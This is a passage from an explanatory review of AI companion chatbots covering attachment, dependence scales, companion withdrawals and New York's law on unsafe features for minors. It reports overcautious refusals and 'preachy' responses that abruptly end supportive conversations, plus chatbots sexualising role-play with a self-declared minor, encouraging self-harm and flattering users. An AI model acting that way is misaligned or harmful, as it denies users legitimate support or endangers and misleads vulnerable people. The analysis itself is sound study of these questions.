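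Other guidance is more cautious about preference. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) lists preferring a chatbot to human relationships as a sign of over-reliance, along with hiding one's use and spending excessive time on it. The two positions are compatible if preference is only a reason to ask more questions. The advisory suggests this reading, since it also tells users to assess whether their use is interfering with life, work or safety.

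AWARE's materials are not fully consistent with its warning. Hudon and colleagues offer a sample note about a patient who uses ChatGPT for one to two hours a day, feels understood by it and is coping better with anxiety. Among the reassuring findings, the note lists that the patient does not describe preferring AI to relationships with people. A trainee who used the note as a template could easily learn to treat such a preference as a bad sign.

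### Two patients who each spend three hours a day

Suppose the widower and the lonely man from earlier sections see the same psychiatrist. Each talks to a companion for three hours a day.

| Domain | The widower | The lonely man |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | Three hours a day, mostly late at night | Three hours a day, mostly late at night |
| Why | The house has been silent since his wife died | People are tiring, and the companion never asks why he hasn't called |
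| Attachment | Calls it a friend, prefers it to most people and would miss it badly | Calls it a friend, prefers it to most people and would miss it badly |
| Reality and risk | Knows it is a program; reports no suicidal thoughts or changes to treatment | Knows it is a program; reports no suicidal thoughts or changes to treatment |
| Effect on functioning | Sleeps late, works afternoons in a shop and sees his daughter every Sunday | Sleeps four hours, has had a warning at work and no longer sees his sister or friends |

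The two men's use and attachment look the same, their reasons differ a little, and the last row differs completely. The psychiatrist would probably record the widower's companion as a way of coping with grief and ask about it again in a few months, in case it stops helping, whereas the lonely man needs help now.

Depression could also explain his problems, and it might have started before he installed the app. The psychiatrist should ask him which came first and, if he agrees, ask his sister too. The psychiatrist might also suggest that he limit his use of the companion to one hour a day for a few weeks. If he then started sleeping and phoned his sister, that would be some evidence that the companion had contributed to his problems.

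Clinicians would disagree about some patients even if they agreed on the facts. Suppose the lonely man sleeps well, does his job and says he is glad to be rid of his friends. He has lost relationships, which count as part of functioning, but the loss is not unwanted. AWARE has no rule for this case, so one psychiatrist may judge that he is content, while another may think he has stopped noticing what he is missing.

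Functional impairment is also easier to see in people who have more to lose. If the widower were retired and had no daughter, he could not lose a job or miss a Sunday visit by spending three hours a night with the companion. He would appear to be functioning as well as before, even if the companion kept him from joining anything new.

### The proposal to treat it as an addiction

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, suggest using the existing concept of behavioural addiction, meaning compulsive involvement in a rewarding activity without any drug. Gambling is the standard example. They list its core features as salience (the activity dominates the person's life), tolerance (they need more of it), impaired control, withdrawal-like distress, and functional impairment. They argue that chatbots can reinforce use in similar ways because they are always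 available, respond immediately to whatever the user says, and carry little risk of rejection.

Their illustrative case is a 30-year-old software developer with a two-year-old child and a husband she found emotionally distant. She began confiding in a chatbot, and over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. Her mood improved at first, but she later noticed that the replies closely resembled what she wished her husband would say, and she became convinced that he was secretly writing them. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, more sleep, psychotherapy, less chatbot use and an explanation of how AI works.

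The case shows how a helpful habit can become part of an illness, but it is weak evidence of addiction. Her use increased and she withdrew from other people, which fits the model, but Treuer and Incze do not report that she tried and failed to cut down, or that cutting down distressed her. She was also short of sleep, caring for an often-ill child and under pressure about returning to work. Treuer and Incze acknowledge that early psychosis or loneliness may lead people to chatbots, and that the case cannot establish a cause.

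The addiction model changes what a clinician might do. Treuer and Incze suggest reducing problematic use gradually, as in other behavioural addictions. For the lonely man, this could mean cutting his use by half an hour each week. A clinician who saw the companion as a substitute for his sister might start by arranging a visit to her and leave his use alone for now. No trial has compared the two approaches.

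### What dependence scales measure

Researchers often define behavioural addiction by six signs: salience, mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Several of these are also ordinary parts of being fond of someone. *Frictionless Love* (2026) used a language model to look for six such signs in users' posts. One was using a companion to regulate emotions, for instance by seeking comfort. On a loose reading, the widower has four of the six signs. He looks forward to the conversation all day, it comforts him, he talks for longer than he did in the spring, and he feels low when the app is down. He has no conflict with anyone over it and has never tried to stop.

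Distress at separation is especially ambiguous. In an addiction model it looks like withdrawal, but De Freitas treats it as one of four established markers of attachment, along with staying close, seeking comfort when distressed and using the relationship as a base from which to explore. Parents who miss their children at university show it too. Clinicians therefore cannot use the widower's low mood when the app is down to decide which model is right.

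In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) built a questionnaire that moves away from addiction criteria, which they say could pathologise adaptive behaviour. They tested it on 526 people in the UK. Six of its 12 items measure *instrumental dependency*, or reliance on AI for decisions and mental work, and six measure *relationship dependency*, the tendency to see AI as a companion or a social being. People rate each item from 1 to 6, so scores on each subscale run from 6 to 36. One instrumental item in the English version, reproduced in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026), is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions".

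The two kinds of dependency seem to be distinct. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) found the same two factors in a Spanish-speaking sample. People who used AI several times a day scored higher on instrumental dependency than those who used it less than daily, but relationship dependency did not differ between the groups. This gives some support to the view in AWARE that how often someone uses AI is a poor guide to what it means to them.

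A high score is still not a sign of illness. Yankouskaya and colleagues say dependency on a language model does not necessarily indicate dysfunction, though it could become a problem in some contexts. The widower and the lonely man both see their companions as friends, so they would probably get similar scores on the relationship subscale. The scale is useful for studying how attachment develops across many people, but the psychiatrist could not use it to determine which of the two men needs treatment.

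What people mean by dependence may also differ from what a questionnaire measures. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, the participants who considered themselves dependent on AI had a median answer of only 2 out of 4 both to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and to an item about feeling uneasy or upset without one. Either the items don't measure what these people mean by dependence, or some people call themselves dependent when they mean only that they use AI a lot.

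### The dispute over gaming disorder

Psychiatrists have had a similar argument about video games. DSM-5 introduced "internet gaming disorder" in 2013 as a provisional diagnosis for further study, and the World Health Organization adopted "gaming disorder" in ICD-11 in 2019. To be diagnosed under ICD-11, a person must have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continued despite negative consequences, generally for at least 12 months. The pattern must also cause significant distress or impairment. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025) write in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* that frequent play alone is not enough for a diagnosis.

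Critics feared that doctors would diagnose many healthy players with gaming disorder and feed a moral panic. *Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder* replies that ICD-11 avoids this by referring explicitly to impairment. ICD-11 also leaves out several of DSM-5's criteria, including tolerance, withdrawal, deceiving others about gaming and playing to escape a bad mood. Musetti and colleagues note that deception and escapism are common among keen players who have no disorder. A companion disorder modelled on ICD-11 would exclude the widower, whereas one that counted comfort, longer sessions and missing the app as symptoms might include him.

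Researchers still disagreed about the diagnosis despite this threshold. In *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder*, van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues (2018) agreed that some people's gaming is related to problems in their lives, but argued that a formal diagnosis needs much stronger evidence than a research category does, and urged the World Health Organization to wait. Some researchers also think that problem gaming is mainly a way of coping with another condition, such as depression. Musetti and colleagues cite a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore that concluded this, and another in which the diagnosis had changed a year later for 60.4% of diagnosed participants, possibly because many had mild cases.

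Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) apply a similar standard to chatbots in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. They found at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all based on criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment, and research on chatbots has not provided it. They worry about unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

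Joël Billieux, one of the three, had earlier co-signed a defence of the gaming diagnosis. His two positions are consistent, because a person can think that impairment is the right test and that the evidence shows it for games but not yet for chatbots. The criticism is therefore stronger against scales that count signs of attachment than against a diagnosis that would require months of serious impairment.

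### Patients who go unrecognised

Billieux signed the defence by Rumpf, Achab and colleagues, *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2018), which argues that a diagnosis makes treatment and prevention easier for the people who need them. *Public health approaches and policy changes after the inclusion of gaming disorder* adds that a recognised category gives clinicians shared terms and lets health services compare data. In a study of chatbot addiction, Shen (2026) accepts that researchers should avoid pathologising everyday behaviour but warns against leaving real problems undiagnosed. The Danish search of psychiatric records, for example, probably missed many cases because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots.

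Symptom checklists can miss people as well. *Who seeks treatment for gaming?* found that patients reported relatively few symptoms of gaming disorder and little distress, even though their everyday functioning was substantially impaired. The paper suggests that gaming may relieve distress by helping people avoid their problems. The lonely man could likewise score low on a distress questionnaire because his evenings with the AI companion make him feel fine. Questions about his job and his sister would be more likely to reveal the problem.

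Much of this supports asking patients about companions more than it supports a new diagnosis. If the lonely man is depressed, his psychiatrist can already diagnose and treat the depression. Someone whose only problem is companion use is a harder case, because without a diagnosis they might struggle to get treatment or insurance that pays for it. A clinician could use ICD-11's residual code for other disorders due to addictive behaviours if the evidence in that case were strong enough. On present evidence, asking routine questions and using that code when needed seem better than creating a new diagnosis. A study that followed heavy users for several years could change this if it found many who had lost control of their use and were seriously impaired, with no other condition to explain it.

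### What professional bodies advise

The American Psychological Association's advisory tells clinicians to proactively ask patients about chatbots and help them set boundaries. It suggests treating AI as a tool for practice, not a replacement for people. For example, someone with social anxiety might rehearse introductions with a chatbot and then try them at a party. It also recommends watching for patterns linked to particular conditions, such as a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeatedly seeking reassurance from a chatbot.

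The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) recommends similar questions about how much patients use a chatbot, what they discuss with it, what they get from it and whether it is replacing something. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that clinicians should ask whether patients use it more when they are sleepless, intoxicated or acutely stressed. This agreement is reassuring about the choice of questions, but it is not independent evidence that asking them helps, because the lists draw on the same clinical habits.

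The American Psychological Association says that the technology has developed faster than research on its effects, and it calls for randomised trials. It justifies giving advice now by arguing that people already use chatbots for mental health support, some chatbots have encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves, and current regulation is inadequate. The American Psychiatric Association (2025) took a similar position in slides for the US Food and Drug Administration. It said that existing research could not be generalised, but that people were misusing chatbots as therapy, this had resulted in harm, and regulation was needed.

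This justification is stronger for some recommendations than for others. By the reasoning about inductive risk, weak evidence is enough when a false alarm does little harm. Asking the widower about his companion takes a few minutes and may cause some embarrassment. But the advisory also recommends that developers limit chatbots' memory, so that users do not get the illusion of a continuous relationship. That recommendation needs better evidence because it would affect every user, including a widower who is comforted when his companion remembers his wife's name. The advisory itself notes that a chatbot may be the only private or psychologically safe outlet for some young people.

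Clinicians' own reports are a limited substitute for that evidence. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports the association's April 2026 survey of 1,242 US psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% said patients were developing some dependency, while 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. These are shares of psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist with one dependent patient out of thirty counts the same as one whose thirty patients are all dependent. Only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey, and psychologists who were worried or enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to respond.

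Some of the advice rests on ideas about what good therapy involves. Mitch Prinstein, who led the group behind the association's new guide for users, says in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI as a second therapist* that therapy "naturally involves gentle friction", which agreeable chatbots do not provide. This is a good reason not to use a chatbot as a therapist, but it is less relevant to someone who wants company at one in the morning, when few people expect a friend to challenge them. The guide advises such users to limit AI so that it does not interfere with sleep, hobbies, school, work or social life. Under this advice, which is close to AWARE's final domain, the widower could keep his three hours.

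## Withdrawing a companion: Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o

The widower can keep spending three hours a night with his companion only while a company keeps running it. Knox and colleagues list this vulnerability to closure among the harmful traits of AI companions. Companies have changed or withdrawn companions many times, and users have often responded with grief. Some observers take this grief as proof that attachment to a machine is bad for people, while others think it proves that the company did the harm by breaking the attachment.

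### Replika, February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. One complaint in *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) comes from a user whose Replika kept sexualising their role-play after they had said they were a minor. Luka, the company behind Replika, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, worldwide and without warning. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, and companions that used to return their advances now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

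Users wrote that they felt heartbroken and sexually rejected, and the moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide hotlines. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 forum posts from January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and the number of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) presents this increase as causal evidence, but De Freitas and colleagues call this part of their work correlational. The increase is good evidence that the update upset some people badly, but 63 posts can't show how many users it affected or how long their distress lasted.

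The team also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those whose companion stayed the same rated their mourning at 8 out of 100 on average, compared with 51 for those whose companion turned cold. The average for a cold companion fell to 39 if the company offered to restore the original. Random assignment makes the causal claim much stronger here, although the loss was imaginary. In a separate survey, 120 Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite brand but less than a pet. They did not expect to be more disappointed than if they lost a favourite car or app, so mourning seems to be different from a customer's annoyance.

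### Soulmate, September 2023

Soulmate, a companion app with thousands of users, announced its closure about a week in advance. Jaime Banks, who studies people's relationships with machines, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Banks reports that most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few users were merely disappointed while others were deeply distraught.

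Most coped by saving their companion's persona and trying to recreate it on another platform. The study had no comparison group and did not measure well-being, so it can't show whether Soulmate had been good for these people. It does suggest that taking away a companion won't necessarily send its users back to other people.

### GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, many with the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model for paying users. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of which model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026, it announced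 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in about two weeks, and it did so on 13 February.

OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could be several hundred thousand people. The percentage also understates demand if it is a share of all ChatGPT users, because those on the free version could not choose GPT-4o.

The protest was partly about attachment. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag and used a language model to sort them by reason. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% GPT-4o's style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could have two reasons. In a smaller sample, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment in 27% of posts (402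 of 1,482). These figures count posts by people who cared enough to campaign, and accounts in Wu's data averaged about ten posts each. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which interprets the movement as grief driven by attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Many users had practical complaints, and one said that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to their business.

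### Character.AI and the wider pattern

In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. Before the ban took effect, it limited them to two hours a day. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, call the ban a much-needed intervention but report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". Adult users now face uncertainty too, because the company has filed for bankruptcy and a buyer could change or close the service.

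*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of them, and commercial or organisational trouble was a reason for 11. For 19 of the disruptions, the team used software to look for signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to adjust for wider trends.

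After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11.5%. If 100 posts in every 10,000 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 111 would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, and there may have been no increase. The estimate was considerably higher for events that removed something users relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic role-play. When users could still access the companion, the researchers usually included an event only if users had visibly objected, so the average probably exaggerates the distress that a typical change causes.

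### Two readings of grief

On the first reading, grief proves that the attachment was harmful, because nobody should depend on a product so heavily that an update leaves them in crisis. Attachment may also make a faulty product harder to fix. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats attachment as a reason users resist model changes, and suggests that regulators need to act before such attachment spreads. On the second reading, the attachment was doing people good, or at least no harm, until a company disrupted it.

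Grief alone can't show whether a companion was good or bad for someone, because people grieve for both kinds of things. A widow may grieve for a good marriage, and a smoker may be miserable in his first week without cigarettes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who role-played as a prince with a loyal female knight. He uninstalled the app because it was taking up more and more of his time and thoughts. He then felt empty and broken, though he apparently still thought he had made the right choice.

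Both readings can be true of the same person. The lonely man's companion may have been causing him to lose his job and contact with his sister, and its sudden disappearance may still have hurt him. To tell which harm was greater, researchers would need to know how he was doing some months later, compared with similar people who had kept their companions. The attachment was probably the main problem if he was sleeping better and seeing his sister again, but the withdrawal probably was if he was still lonelier than those people. The data from Do and colleagues end after 14 days, which is too soon to tell.

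Zhao and colleagues' trial of two weeks without AI is the closest thing to such a test. Participants who gave up AI saw more people in person than the control group did, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they could use it again. This favours the first reading only slightly, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, all had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and they knew they would get it back. Someone who considered GPT-4o their partner would probably have declined to take part.

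Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s made a better comparison possible. Users aged 17 and nine months lost access in November 2025, while those aged 18 and three months kept it. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a difference in their sleep, friendships or mood the following February would probably be due to the ban. Researchers would need the company's help to find these users, and the comparison would work only if the company had enforced the age limit reliably.

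### Four views of attachment to a machine

Better data would not end the dispute, because people also disagree about what makes a life go well. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the classic argument from deception in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002). He argued that older people gain much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is, and that it is wrong to build products that encourage the delusion, even if they make people happier. The argument is strongest when the user is content. Suppose a man's wife has only pretended to love him for thirty years, and he never finds out. Many people would say that his life lacked something important, however happy he felt. An AI companion's affection is also a pretence, since on most views no one is there to feel it.

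Users can know that they are talking to a program and still rely on not thinking about it. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, some participants imagined learning that their companion could now talk to over 8,000 other users and be in love with over 600 of them. They rated their mourning at 40 out of 100, compared with 14 for participants whose companion stayed the same. Commercial companions already serve many users at once and can declare love to all of them, so part of the comfort some users feel seems to depend on an exclusivity that the product never had.

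A second view is that companions displace goods that only people can give. A friend could have spent the evening with someone else and chose to spend it with you. Friends also need things from you, and part of the value of friendship is looking after them. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, raised a related worry that if people leave more of the listening and comforting to endlessly patient systems, they may come to expect different things of each other. There is limited evidence that this is happening, and Zhang and colleagues attributed only a tiny loss of well-being among Character.AI users to spending less time with people. The view also applies less to someone like the widower at one in the morning, when there is nobody for the companion to displace.

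A third view is that adults should be free to choose their own comforts. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them. We let adults drink alone, pray to gods that others think imaginary and watch television every night, and a companion may be no worse than any of these. On this view, Luka was wrong to take role-play from adults everywhere in order to protect children. China has gone further than Luka. Its rules of July 2026 prohibit AI tools from inducing emotional dependence or damaging users' real relationships, according to TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*.

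However, users' right to choose a consolation does not oblige a particular company to supply it, just as a pub can close even if its regulars are heartbroken. The users' claim is stronger if the company encouraged them to count on the companion, and Replika sold lifetime subscriptions for about $300. Their claim is weaker if they did not choose fully voluntarily, for example because the app was designed to make leaving painful.

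The last view is that when users say a companion helps them, the burden of proof is on anyone who disagrees. Doctors usually accept what patients say about their own pain, and experiments have confirmed that companions relieve loneliness for a short time. But users can be wrong about some benefits more easily than others. The widower can hardly be mistaken about feeling comforted, but he could easily be wrong that his life is better than it would have been without the companion, because he has never seen the alternative.

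Each view contains a factual claim that an experiment could overturn and a value judgement that it could not.

| View | Result that would count against it | Question that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated affection deceives even contented users | Users have accurate beliefs about their companion, and reminders of how it works don't reduce their comfort | Is a pleasant illusion bad for someone who never suffers from it? |
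| Companions crowd out human goods | Heavy users who lose their companion don't spend any more time with people | Is human company worth more than a comfort that someone prefers? |
| Adults may choose their own consolations | Many users want to stop and can't, or would not have started if they had understood the design | May others overrule a free and informed choice? |
| Reported benefits count unless shown false | Users who report benefits do worse than similar people without a companion | Who should have to prove the point while nobody knows? |

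Attachment to a machine is therefore bad in itself only if one of these value judgements is correct. The deception argument comes closest to showing that it is bad in itself, because it applies even to an attachment with no bad effects.

### When the safeguard does the harm

Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a chatbot can harm users when a safety rule abruptly ends a warm conversation. When someone confides in it about trauma or self-harm, the chatbot switches to a scripted message and a hotline number. The user may feel rejected when they most need support and be less willing to seek help again. Like Morrin, Ni and Yang compare this to a therapist abandoning a patient.

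There is little direct evidence. Their main example is one anonymous social media post by a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" until a safety warning interrupted. They describe their paper as a conceptual framework, not an empirical study. The post makes it plausible that such harm occurs, but nobody knows how often, or how it compares with the harm the same refusals prevent.

Other sources suggest that clumsy safeguards have drawbacks. In the post announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still gave unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses". Some users complained that ChatGPT switched models during conversations with the one they preferred for emotional support. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that users angry about tighter filters often asked for or recommended platforms with looser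 ones. A safeguard that drives people to a less careful company may leave them worse off than a milder one would have.

Much of this harm comes from how a company makes a change, so a gradual or announced change could avoid it. For refusals, Ni and Yang suggest that the chatbot explain its limits before a crisis, acknowledge the user's distress, state the rule in plain language and offer a choice, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. Nobody has yet tested the whole procedure. There is some experimental support for announcing withdrawals. In a 2026 experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than those whose interaction stopped suddenly, and the warning helped the most attached people most.

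The evidence from real withdrawals is more mixed. In Do and colleagues' data, loneliness rose more after events where the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version. Adequate notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction. The analysis covered only 19 events, so it could easily have missed a difference, and users who had notice may have done some of their grieving before the change. But notice clearly doesn't remove the loss. Soulmate's users had a week's notice and still mourned, and #keep4o posts peaked around GPT-4o's announced retirement, not its sudden removal in August.

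Giving users an option to go back also has more mixed effects than the imagined-update experiment suggests. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. A company that intends to withdraw a companion for good should therefore probably say so, give a date and let people save what they want to keep. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, its users got six more months with it, but they may also have learned that protesting can reverse a withdrawal.

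Some dangers are too urgent for a farewell period. If a companion is sexualising conversations with children, giving two weeks' notice would prolong the harm. But a danger to some users rarely requires an abrupt change for all of them. Luka could have immediately blocked erotic role-play for anyone whose age it had not verified, and told verified adults when and why it would end for them.

Bankruptcy is harder to plan for, because a company that has run out of money may be unable to keep its servers running while people say goodbye. Embodied, which made a companion robot for children called Moxie, still released software intended to preserve the robot's basic functions when it lost its funding.

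## New York's list of unsafe features for minors

Character.AI chose to end open-ended chat for under-18s, but from 1 January 2027, New York will set limits for nearly every company whose chatbot interacts with minors in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, Senate Bill 9051-B, on 28 October 2026. Its text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A company that provides any of them to a minor breaks the law, whether or not the child is harmed.

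### The twelve features

The table groups the features by what they have in common.

| Group | What a chatbot may not do with a minor |
|---|---|
| Claims to be human or to feel | Suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine without feelings |
| Claimed relationships | State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure |
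| Opinions and flattery | Present output as its own opinion or make emotional appeals; flatter the user or be sycophantic |
| Questions about emotions | Ask about or discuss the user's emotions beyond responding directly to a prompt |
| Old personal information | Use health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session |
| Secrecy and isolation | Encourage the user to keep conversations secret, withdraw from people or avoid seeking help |
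| Dangerous or sexual content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse; produce sexually explicit material |
| Engagement over safety | Pursue engagement in a way that overrides its safety guardrails |
| Later additions | Use any other feature that the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors |

Some of these bans are broader than they first appear. For example, the ban on human characters covers fictional ones and has no exception for role-play that the child requests. A chatbot therefore could not answer a student's questions as Lady Macbeth, even if the student asked it to.

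The limit on personal information can also be much shorter than twelve hours, because it covers anything from an earlier session, even one that ended ten minutes ago. The limit has an obvious purpose, since memory is one of the features that make companions engaging, but the text contains no exception for safety. Suppose a girl mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a biscuit recipe on Tuesday. A chatbot that left out the nuts because of Monday's message would be relying on health information that the law no longer lets it use. The same applies if she mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks an ambiguous question about medicines on Tuesday.

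### Who is covered, and what a violation costs

The law applies to any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes ChatGPT and Claude as well as Replika. It exempts companies' internal systems, and chatbots that provide customer service, research help or technical assistance if they can't respond on other topics. A research tool that refuses to discuss anything else might be exempt, but a general-purpose assistant that helps with homework is not.

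A company may provide the twelve features only to users it has established are adults, using a method the state permits. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks are in force, a company can accept a user's word that they are under 18 but not that they are over 18. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either avoid government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires the company to keep it. These rules also affect adults. If the widower lived in New York, he would have to show that he was an adult before his companion could bring up his late wife's name from an earlier conversation.

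Only the attorney general can enforce the law, although members of the public can submit complaints through a website. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the conduct, take the company's profits from it, order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it, and impose a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The law does not define a single violation, so the total depends on how a court counts them. Suppose an app sends each of 1,000 teenagers ten messages saying it missed them. The maximum penalty is $25,000 if the court counts the feature as one violation, $25 million if it counts one violation per teenager, and $250 million if it counts one per message.

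### A judgement of harm made in advance

To obtain a penalty, the attorney general has to prove that a company provided one of the features to a user without properly establishing that the user was an adult. A transcript and the company's records of age checks could be enough. The state doesn't have to prove that the feature hurt or upset the child, because the legislature has already judged these features too dangerous to allow for any minor on almost any chatbot. To recover damages, however, the state would need evidence of a loss.

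Banning specific features avoids the question of causation that makes lawsuits over deaths slow and uncertain. It also lets the state act before a child is hurt. But the law bans harmless uses of a feature along with harmful ones, so the case for each ban depends on how often the feature does harm and what children lose without it.

Even a small chance that a feature is dangerous can justify a ban if children lose little without it, according to the reasoning about inductive risk. The bans on sexual content and on encouraging self-harm are easy to justify this way, because children lose nothing of value. The bans on flattery and on questions about emotions are harder to justify. In experiments, companions seemed to relieve loneliness mainly because people felt heard, so a chatbot that can't ask a lonely teenager how they feel may be less comforting. But research on both benefits and harms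 has mostly studied adults, so the legislature had little direct evidence about minors.

The bill's supporters mainly cited evidence about exposure. In New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Attorney General Letitia James refers to "overwhelming evidence" that too many children encounter inappropriate and dangerous content on chatbots. Common Sense Media helped develop the bill, and its fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, cites the group's own survey of teenagers' companion use, tests in which chatbots readily produced sexual content and dangerous advice, the stories of several young people, and seven lawsuits against OpenAI. The tests support the bans on dangerous and sexual content, but they are much weaker support for a ban on flattery. Most of the seven lawsuits concern adults.

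### Three ordinary sentences

Whether the list prohibits a harmless-looking sentence can depend on how the sentence is interpreted. Suppose a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT about being bullied, and it replies, "I'm glad you told me." Read literally, the reply suggests that the chatbot feels a human emotion, and the law prohibits that suggestion. A company could argue that "I'm glad" is a polite phrase, like "I'm afraid we're closed", and that nobody takes it as a claim about feelings, but a 15-year-old who has just confided in a chatbot might well do so. The company could avoid the problem with "Telling someone was a good step", which offers similar encouragement without claiming a feeling. OpenAI's sample reply on emotional reliance, in which ChatGPT says it is glad that the user enjoys their conversations, would need a similar change for minors.

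Telling a minor "Good work on that essay" is probably legal if the essay is good, because flattery usually means excessive or insincere praise. But the law does not define flattery, so the attorney general might have to argue about whether a teenager's essay is good. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, gives the example of an AI tutor that says, "I think you did a great job on that answer." This wording means much the same but is riskier, because "I think" presents the praise as the tutor's own opinion.

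The third sentence is "Are you still worried about the exam?" If the student has just written that they are worried, the question may count as a direct response. If they mentioned the worry an hour ago and have since been practising algebra, the question looks like an unprompted one about emotions. If they mentioned it yesterday, the chatbot is also using personal information from an earlier session. This is the clearest violation of the three, although a kind teacher would ask the same question. A supporter of the law could reply that a teacher has a real relationship with the student, whereas a chatbot that asks such questions encourages the student to believe it has one too.

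### Objections to the list

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, raises the same difficulty in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Gluck calls several of the categories broadly worded or undefined and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued in June that companies could not tell in advance whether their products complied. One of its examples, that the ban on encouraging isolation could stop chatbots from giving basic public health warnings, is weak because a court is unlikely to punish a company for telling a child with flu to stay at home.

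The other main objection is that the law covers far more than companions. In a memo that Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* dates to 9 May, the Business Council objects that the bill covers tutoring and language-learning tools and has no exemption for education. It argues that poorer students who use AI instead of a private tutor would lose most. It also objects that a company could be liable even if its chatbot disclosed in every conversation that it was an AI, and that companies would have no chance to correct a mistake before being penalized. CCIA adds that minors might move to foreign companies that US authorities can't easily reach. This is plausible, since some adults who were angry about tighter filters recommended platforms with looser ones.

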